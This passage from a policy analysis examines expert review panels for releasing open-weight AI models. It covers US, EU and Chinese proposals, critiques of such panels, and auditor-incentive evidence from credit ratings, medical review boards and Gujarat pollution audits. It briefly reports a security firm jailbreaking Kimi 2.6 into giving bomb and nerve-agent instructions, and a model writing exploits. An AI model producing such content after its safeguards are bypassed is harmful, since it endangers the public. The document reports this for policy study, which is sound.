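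Only a state can enforce a panel's refusal against anyone other than the developer. MacCarthy wants mandatory reviews of open models, with a ban on those that fail. He concedes that some people would still get the weights, but a US ban could apply to hosting sites and cloud companies, and he expects ordinary businesses would then avoid the model. He would also make compliance a condition of selling in the US market, which would put pressure on foreign developers.

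### A duty to submit to testing, with no pass mark

The most developed US bill on testing before release is U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide the code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, so a month-long violation would cost at least ten times Illinois's maximum for a repeat offence.

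The bill covers open weights, because its definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source system. It also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use as a developer. A small company that fine-tuned a very large open model and republished it would apparently have to join the programme too.

Government teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to defeat each model's safeguards, and the developer would then get a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no score that a model has to reach, and a developer that had handed over everything required could publish the weights the next day without waiting for the report.

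Experts would therefore neither decide on a release nor advise on whether to allow it. Their results would inform a plan for permanent federal oversight, which the energy secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

MIRI, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as an institutional foundation for later governance. Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), also expects the bill to grow into active regulation, but notes that it provides no new money. Without its own budget, the programme would have to compete with the department's other work for staff and computing.

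### Proposals to let government stop a release

Several proposals in 2026 went further. One was the FRONTIER Act, announced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

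The word "imminent" could be a problem for open-weight models because a published model may do its worst damage months later, after somebody has modified it. The developer could then argue that no harm is imminent on the day of release. A law meant for open weights should treat publication as the last chance to act.

Other proposals divide the work differently:

- **The Senate negotiators' draft.** The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws.
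- **Anthropic's draft.** Independent evaluators would examine developers and report an immediate danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a judge to halt the model, since no agency could suspend one on its own. These details come from Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays Reuters and Politico. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported.
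- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new cabinet department to approve certain advanced models before deployment. It could also order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft leave the decision to government, subject to the courts, while Anthropic's draft gives it to a judge. There is a reasonable argument for letting government decide, since voters can remove a government but not a panel. However, the experts' independence then protects the public only to the extent that officials heed their advice. A law could strengthen that protection by having the experts publish a recommendation before the decision and requiring the secretary to follow it or explain why not.

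Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would require independent audits before developers release covered models, but it is a set of principles, not yet a bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that senators had left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, whom the European Commission selects after an open call. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives them renewable two-year terms and reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU and other European Economic Area countries. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests that covers close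 relatives. An earlier draft required members to have no conflict of interest, but the final version requires only independence from model providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

The European Commission announced the first 60 members of its expert panel on 1 June 2026. If at least 31 members agree, the panel can alert the EU's AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. The office has two weeks to process a complete alert and decides whether to investigate or close the matter. The panel can send an alert at any time in a model's life, but an alert does not oblige the developer to postpone release.

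### China's second review by experts

China's rules matter here because its companies lead in open-weight models. In April 2026, ten government agencies issued measures on AI ethics review, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Universities and companies that work on AI must set up ethics committees. Under the parent rules, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, a committee needs at least seven members, some from other organisations.

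A review works like this:

1. The project's leader submits a technical plan, an assessment of the ethical risks and a plan for emergencies.
2. The committee, or an outside service centre that the company has hired, normally decides within 30 days.
3. If the project is on a national list, a group of experts organised by a local authority or ministry checks that decision and gives an opinion within another 30 days.
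4. The committee or centre makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion.

The list covers the development of three kinds of system: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations where safety or health is at risk. China Electronics News also describes the last step as the committee's or centre's decision. So the experts formally advise, although a company would presumably find it awkward to go against a group the government had convened.

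The measures do not mention publishing weights. A powerful chatbot might count as a system that can sway public opinion, but even then its developer can skip the second review if the generative AI service already goes through registration or approval that takes ethics into account.

One provision might still apply to the release of a model's weights. A listed project needs a new review and a new expert opinion when its ethical risks change significantly, and publishing the weights of a model that had only been available as a hosted service would arguably be such a change. But project leaders are supposed to identify and report these changes, so a company that saw no new risk might never request a review. The system is also new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry would start with a pilot in selected provinces.

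### Review without consequences

In May 2026, the White House was considering a working group of officials and technology executives to plan the vetting of new models. The review would not necessarily have blocked a release. Hatheway objected that month that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent. The programme that emerged that summer was voluntary and reportedly did not cover open-weight models.

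Her first objection applies to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Its supporters could answer that Congress needs measurements before it can set a sensible limit, and that collecting them is worthwhile even if no model fails in the meantime. That is a reasonable argument for testing hosted models, which a later law could still restrict, but a weak one for open weights, because weights published during the years of data-gathering stay published. A small amendment would help by barring the developer from releasing the weights until it had received the report and the government had had a fixed time to respond.

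As a remedy, Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes, with their own computing resources and stable funding, that would test models before and after deployment and publish the results. They would be more independent than the White House's group, but her proposal doesn't give them the power to stop a release either.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and slow procedure

Government reviewers may be as hard to scrutinise as the companies whose models they test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing and for a report to the model's developer, but does not require the report to be published. Without publication, outsiders would not learn whether the testers had missed something or whether anyone had ignored their warnings. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a test shows how to build a weapon, but not everything needs to be secret. The EU publishes its panel members' names,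 CVs and interests, along with opinions that contain no confidential business information or strategic secrets.

Staffing is a harder problem. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who can evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Private owners also hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Academics often depend on company partnerships for computing, so even a panel of professors may have industry ties.

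The EU filled all 60 seats under a rule against working for AI providers. This shows that independent people can be found, but it is little evidence of how well they could test a new model. A release panel would need far fewer members. They could come from virology and computer security as well as machine learning, and could judge results produced by a well-paid technical staff. This would work only if the legislature paid for the staff and the computing, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money.

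Governments can be slow to set up expert panels. The EU opened its call for members in June 2025 and took almost a year to announce them, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, changing the 10²⁶ threshold would require a joint resolution of Congress, so efficient new models could fall below it for years.

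Once a panel exists, individual reviews can be much quicker. The EU's two weeks and China's 30 days are short enough for a developer to plan around, as long as the review period cannot keep restarting. An appeal could take far longer, so the law should set a deadline for it and keep the weights private until the appeal is decided.

### Political pressure in place of commercial pressure

A panel that is independent of developers may still depend heavily on the politicians who appoint it. A draft of the Great American AI Act would establish the US testing centre in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre has already lost two directors in a year, and President Trump fired the entire National Science Board, as PYMNTS (2026) reported.

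Politicians might press panels to approve models. Officials who want American open models to beat Chinese ones would have an obvious reason to do so. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation.

Officials might also use the panel against a company they dislike. Yeni Şafak notes that the administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Whether or not those decisions were justified, they show that a government can put heavy pressure on a developer without a panel. MacCarthy calls the summer's review programme "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse risk export controls or other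 intervention. A statute that required officials to give reasons and defend them in court would restrain such pressure.

Court review is a much weaker check on improper approvals than on improper refusals, because a developer will appeal if the government blocks its model but has no reason to appeal if an official overrules the experts and approves it. The law would have to let someone else bring that case, such as a state attorney general or a minority of the panel, and give them a few days to file before the developer could post the weights.

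## The case against review panels for open weights

Release panels have critics on two sides. Some oppose any outside review before publication and think it would do more harm than releasing most of the models it blocked. Others want a real check on developers but expect a panel to provide only the appearance of one.

### The letter of July 2026

Opponents of restrictions organised quickly in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration was considering a response that might include sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to two senior officials to oppose a ban. They argued that losing access to foreign models would weaken them and give the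 AI giants a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

Two days later Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. According to Microsoft, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

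The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition at every level of the industry, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They don't mention release panels, and they favour rigorous evaluation, so a company could sign the letter and still support a panel that rarely refused a release. Their request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is harder to reconcile with a panel, because a panel that waited for harm in the outside world would always rule too late.

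Opponents of review panels also expect openness to improve safety, because more people can find and fix a model's flaws. A case in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* supports the claim about finding flaws, but not the one about fixing them. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to ignore its safety rules, until it produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told Moonshot and heard nothing back. Even if Moonshot had fixed the problem, the fix would not have reached the copies people had already downloaded.

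Some of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia, for example, benefits when additional models increase demand for its chips, as Axios notes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). But OpenAI and Google also signed, and they sell access to closed models, so not every signatory is simply defending its own business model.

### The marginal-risk test

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) that proposals to restrict open models rested on thin evidence. For example, studies warning that language models could give out dangerous biological information did not mention that the same information was on Wikipedia. The researchers, mostly at Stanford and Princeton, wanted to know how much risk open models add beyond that already posed by closed models and search engines.

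The next year Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that question into a test with six steps. A panel that applied it to a release would have to:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government's cyber unit pose different threats.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models. Attackers have used automated tools to find software flaws for many years.
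3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, rewards for people who report software flaws, and criminal law.
4. Produce evidence that the open model would add to the harm despite those defences. The panel can also compare open release with a hosted version of the model, but it can't assume that the hosted version's safeguards work.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the model themselves.
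6. State its uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They then applied the steps to two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop, and the researchers saw no good defence.

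The cybersecurity result also shows how quickly a panel's ruling can go out of date. In 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had automated searches for flaws with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By October 2026 Epoch AI had listed the experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits. This was not an attack, and writing an exploit differs from finding a flaw, but a panel could no longer rely on the 2024 result.

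The fourth step is the hardest for a panel, because most evidence of misuse appears after release. The panel would have to accept experiments instead, especially malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers did this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, which they tested without malicious fine-tuning. If anything, this difference made gpt-oss look more dangerous. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well. The best models on this test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

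A panel could reasonably have approved gpt-oss because similar models were already public. It could then have approved the next model because gpt-oss was public, and so on. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up this way even when each release looks acceptable. A panel could also compare each model with the open models available on a fixed date. It would not make sense to refuse a model on that comparison alone if people could download an equivalent, but the panel could use it to warn the government that total risk was growing.

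The marginal-risk argument therefore defeats the case for a panel that refuses models merely because they are capable, but not for one that adopts the marginal-risk test. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that the test is not a complete basis for release decisions, since it covers only known risks and provides no way to weigh them against the benefits of release. Weak evidence of added risk also doesn't show that the added risk is small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still describes it as unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones, so a panel's decision in a close case would depend on who has the burden of proof.

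### Small developers and closed rivals

A rule that treats all developers alike can still burden open ones more. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a duty to watermark a model's output. A company that hosts its model can comply, but current text watermarks do not survive if a user modifies the model. Open developers are also more likely to be short of money. A panel would require them to prepare evidence and wait for a ruling, which a large company could do more easily than a university laboratory.

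A high capability threshold would address most of this objection. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, so a panel that reviewed only models near the frontier would not affect most academic work. Tse and colleagues recommend intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standardised tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for the rest. The threshold should depend on what a model can do rather than on who made it, because a small company can also publish a dangerous model. Minor changes to models that have already passed review should be exempt, because otherwise thousands of hobbyists would need a ruling.

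With a high threshold, the panel would miss some of the best-documented harm. Image models that people use to make sexual pictures of children, or of adults without their consent, need far less computing than the leading language models. Bommasani and colleagues used this mismatch to argue against licensing expensive models. It is a good reason not to expect a release panel to stop such images, but it has little bearing on whether a panel should review a model that can write exploits.

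Prior review could also help closed companies by slowing down their open competitors. It could penalise the more transparent developers, since the major open developers scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed ones in a 2023 transparency index by Bommasani and colleagues. This objection is decisive against a panel that reviews only open models and has no deadline. Closed companies would gain much less if their models of similar capability also needed testing before launch and the panel had to rule within 30 days. In the United States, the government's voluntary programme reportedly exempts open weights, so the imbalance currently favours open developers.

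### Review as a restraint on speech

In the United States, critics can also argue that a panel with legal force would be a censor. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before posting encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

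The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code. The *Bernstein* judges emphasised that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and nobody reads billions of weights that way. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and publish them as part of their scientific work. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept.

A legislature could reduce the risk by following *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court set limits on film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and prove its case there. A release panel under these rules would have to meet a short deadline and carry the burden of proof, so the developer could publish if the evidence were uncertain.

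The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so the First Amendment objection applies to panels created by law, and perhaps to laws that forbid release without a private verifier's approval. It does not apply to a panel whose rulings a developer has freely agreed to follow.

### Publication in other countries

A national panel cannot stop anyone abroad from releasing a model. If an American panel blocked a model's release, users might download a Chinese one instead, and American developers would lose influence with no gain in safety. Chinese models already lead American ones in downloads on Hugging Face.

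That lead shows that users have an alternative, but not that panels drive releases abroad, because no country had a panel when the lead arose. The objection is also weakest for the most capable models. If a model were well ahead of every open competitor, users would have no foreign equivalent to download, at least for a while. Raschka's narrowest estimate of the gap between closed and open models was about three months, and a refusal might gain roughly that much time.

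Developers in China don't always publish weights immediately either. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, report that the company released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The Chinese government may also impose its own controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. These include the weights of some very large or highly ranked models, such as Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Exporters had to start registering at once, although it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, according to Shivam's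 *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The draft would ease the rules for open-source work through automatic licences, so it may not slow the publication of weights much.

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. Whenever a panel delayed or refused a model, researchers could record how long it took someone in another country to publish weights that matched its capabilities, including after malicious fine-tuning. If it took two weeks, the panel would have achieved almost nothing, but nine months would have given software makers and health agencies time to prepare.

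Researchers would also need to know whether the panel had caused developers and users to move. They could compare models just above the review threshold with models just below it, before and after reviews began. If American releases fell above the threshold and foreign ones replaced them, while nothing similar happened below it, the panel would be the likely cause. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may download it once for thousands of employees. The plan described in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* would provide better data if the administration adopted it, because American companies would have to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

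### Approval as cover

Other critics think a panel would make it too easy for companies to release models. A company can decide to release a model, invite respected experts to review it, and then cite their approval. The experts lend their reputations to a decision they did not make, and legislators may conclude that someone is already dealing with the problem. Critics of company ethics programmes call this "ethics washing".

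Critics of review panels can point to Meta, which made its largest content policy change in years without consulting the Oversight Board, and to the ethics boards at Google and Axon, which lasted only as long as the companies found them convenient. A panel's approval could be especially valuable to a developer releasing open weights. If someone later used the model in an attack, the developer could not recall the model but could say that independent experts had agreed to its release. In California, a favourable audit might also help the developer in court.

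This argument is decisive against a panel that first sees a model after the launch date is fixed and that the developer can ignore or dissolve. It is less convincing against a panel that can make the developer wait. To test whether reviews matter, a panel could get the developer's release plan before the review starts and later publish it beside what the developer actually did. If 20 reviews changed nothing, the critics would probably be right, unless developers had improved their plans in advance because they expected a review. In that case, their testing should be better than that of developers with no panel.

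Even a strong panel might weaken public demand for legislation, however it is designed. Any voluntary safety measure carries the same risk, including the developer's own tests, but few people would want companies to stop testing for that reason.

Giving a panel more power in order to satisfy these critics would further alarm those who signed the July letter. Limiting review to models above a high capability threshold would reduce this conflict, because the panel could have strong powers over a few models and none over the rest.

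### Amodei's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the letter. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. Amodei replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

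He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. But he disagrees that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He thinks regulators should use tests to determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, rather than assuming the answers.

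Treating open and closed models equally removes much of the competition objection, and the exemption removes most of the objection about small developers. This is a notable concession from a company that sells closed models, although a large company could still afford the testing more easily than a new competitor. Mandatory tests are also a stronger check than a board that a company sets up for itself. But Amodei does not say in the statement who would judge the results or what would happen to a model that failed. A release panel could decide both, while Anthropic's draft bill would leave halting a dangerous model to a judge.

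He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson gave similar reasons for the October proposal, including the danger that malicious groups could acquire AI that writes harmful code. But under the automatic licences for open-source work, a developer would only have to register the export, and the spokesperson did not mention a safety test.

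## Who pays the reviewers and who chooses them

A panel's approval is useful only if the panel was free to refuse it. When developers pay for reviews, a developer that dislikes a ruling can take its next model to a different reviewer. Supporters of private verifiers expect licences and reputation to keep these reviewers honest. People who prefer a trust, a levy or a public panel doubt that a reviewer will keep turning down a client whose fees it depends on.

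In most outside review, the company under review pays the reviewer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) warned in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that an AI developer that chooses and pays its reviewers can press them for friendly treatment. They argued partly from the collapse of Enron, whose outside auditors failed to report its fraud. The best measurements of the problem also come from outside AI, in bond ratings, medical research and factory pollution.

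### What a refusal costs the reviewer

Some invented figures show how the incentive works. Suppose a reviewer charges $2 million per model and expects five more reviews from the same developer. If it refuses to approve the current model, there is a 60 percent chance that the developer takes all five elsewhere. The expected cost of refusing is:

0.6 × 5 × $2 million = $6 million

Approving a dangerous model is also risky. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone traces the harm back to the review and the reviewer has to pay a $40 million penalty. The expected cost of the wrong approval is:

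0.05 × $40 million = $2 million

A reviewer that cared only about money would approve a model it knew to be dangerous, because approving it would cost $4 million less than refusing. A higher penalty could change that, but at the same 5 percent risk it would have to exceed $120 million, sixty times the fee. A small testing firm would go bankrupt long before paying that much.

If an outside body draws the reviewer for each model by lot, the reviewer's chance of future work no longer depends on its ruling, so the $6 million cost of refusing disappears. Approving the dangerous model still costs $2 million, so refusing is now cheaper.

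These figures count the whole fee as profit. If the reviewer kept only a quarter of each fee after paying its testers, losing the client would cost it $1.5 million, and it would do better to refuse even if the developer chose the reviewer. The temptation is therefore greatest when reviews are most profitable. Skipping the expensive tests can make them more profitable.

A reviewer chosen by lot would face no penalty for wrongly refusing a safe model, so a nervous one might refuse too often. Someone has to check both how often reviewers refuse safe models and how often they approve unsafe ones.

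### Bond ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to buy these ratings, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bonds being rated. An issuer that expects a poor grade from one agency can forum shop by trying another.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to thousands of securities built from American home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share and pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, but also flawed computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight.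 An agency paid by investors might have made many of the same mistakes with the same models.

Two studies from 2011, both summarised by Duflo and colleagues, do more to separate bias from honest error. Griffin and Tang compared two teams' ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds) within one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap predicted later downgrades. So some people in the agency had a better estimate than the one it sold. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose, as we would expect from the invented figures above.

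The competition between private regulators that Clark and Hadfield propose may reward leniency. Becker and Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of Fitch as a rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and less useful for predicting defaults.

Reformers have tried to change how credit rating agencies get paid. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got them to agree to charge issuers upfront. An agency that gives a low rating then keeps its fee, but it can still lose the issuer's future business. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign raters to complex securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion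 the following year, but it did not introduce an assignment system, so issuers went on choosing their raters.

### Commercial review of medical research

Universities and hospitals run many of the institutional review boards (IRBs) that review research on human subjects, but some are independent firms that charge for their reviews. In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether these firms would approve a bad study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the results.

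GAO's investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the government's examples of "significant risk". The investigators sent the study plan to three independent boards, chosen because they required fairly little initial paperwork. One board approved the plan unanimously after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, which it could have disproved by searching the FDA's public database. It also never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

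The other two boards asked so many detailed questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one later called the plan "awful", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

So two of the three firms turned down a paying client. Three boards chosen for their light paperwork are too few to show how common careless approval was. But a company shopping for approval needs only one board to say yes. If the device had been real, the company could have started testing it on people with the first board's approval, even though the other two had refused. When GAO later contacted one of the stricter boards, someone there asked whether somebody else had approved the device.

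The investigators also tested the demand for lenient reviewers. They created a fake board with a mailbox for an address and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board its documents and asked it to approve another clinic for a trial that involved invasive surgery. Five other companies made enquiries. The government listed the fake board in its official directory. The office responsible had three employees for about 600 registrations and applications a month, and it did not check whether the information was true. California's planned registry of AI auditors could make bad reviewers look legitimate in the same way if nobody checks the entries.

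ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB. Coast admitted to "vulnerabilities" in its system, promised reforms and agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies. It later closed. A wrong approval can put a reviewer out of business, but in this case that happened only after an undercover investigation. Until then, Coast had been approving drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies.

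According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), independent boards reviewed 25 percent of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, although pandemic restrictions on universities may have inflated the later figure. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the research that independent boards reviewed in 2021.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed could make such firms give less attention to the people in the studies. Others pointed out that the investment had paid for better-trained staff. Nobody can say which effect is larger, because the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs have never assessed how well the boards protect people. The agencies also inspect few of the roughly 2,300 boards. One aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133.

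Some firms forbid board members to own shares in the company, keep sales staff out of meetings, or stop investors from seeing which studies are under review. These rules protect individual members from pressure, but the firm still needs clients. Some firms also sell other services to the companies whose research they review, such as advice on designing a trial, so a disappointed client could withdraw that business too. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because the university receives money for the research. An AI developer that moved its reviews from an outside firm to an internal committee would have the same conflict.

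### Auditors drawn by lot in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that a different payment system can change reviewers' behaviour comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, so some auditors evidently were not taking all the measurements.

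In 2009 and 2010 Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test another system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
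- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. At the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of these plants without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported that 7 percent of readings broke the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

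Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors joining the new system does not explain the result.

The plants then cut their pollution by 28 percent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was likely to shut down. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. A release panel's honest findings would likewise achieve little if the developer could ignore them.

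The trial tested all the changes together, so the researchers cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep attracting clients despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could simply pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution jumped at the new-rule plants when the bonus began. Some false reporting continued even with all the changes in place. The trial also ran for only two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

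According to 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, Gujarat cited it when adopting random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price, according to J-PAL. India issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. These rules also assign auditors at random, and they bar auditors with personal, financial or professional links to a project, Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reported. India now assigns environmental auditors much as the US Senate wanted to assign credit raters, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees, rotation of auditors and repeat audits.

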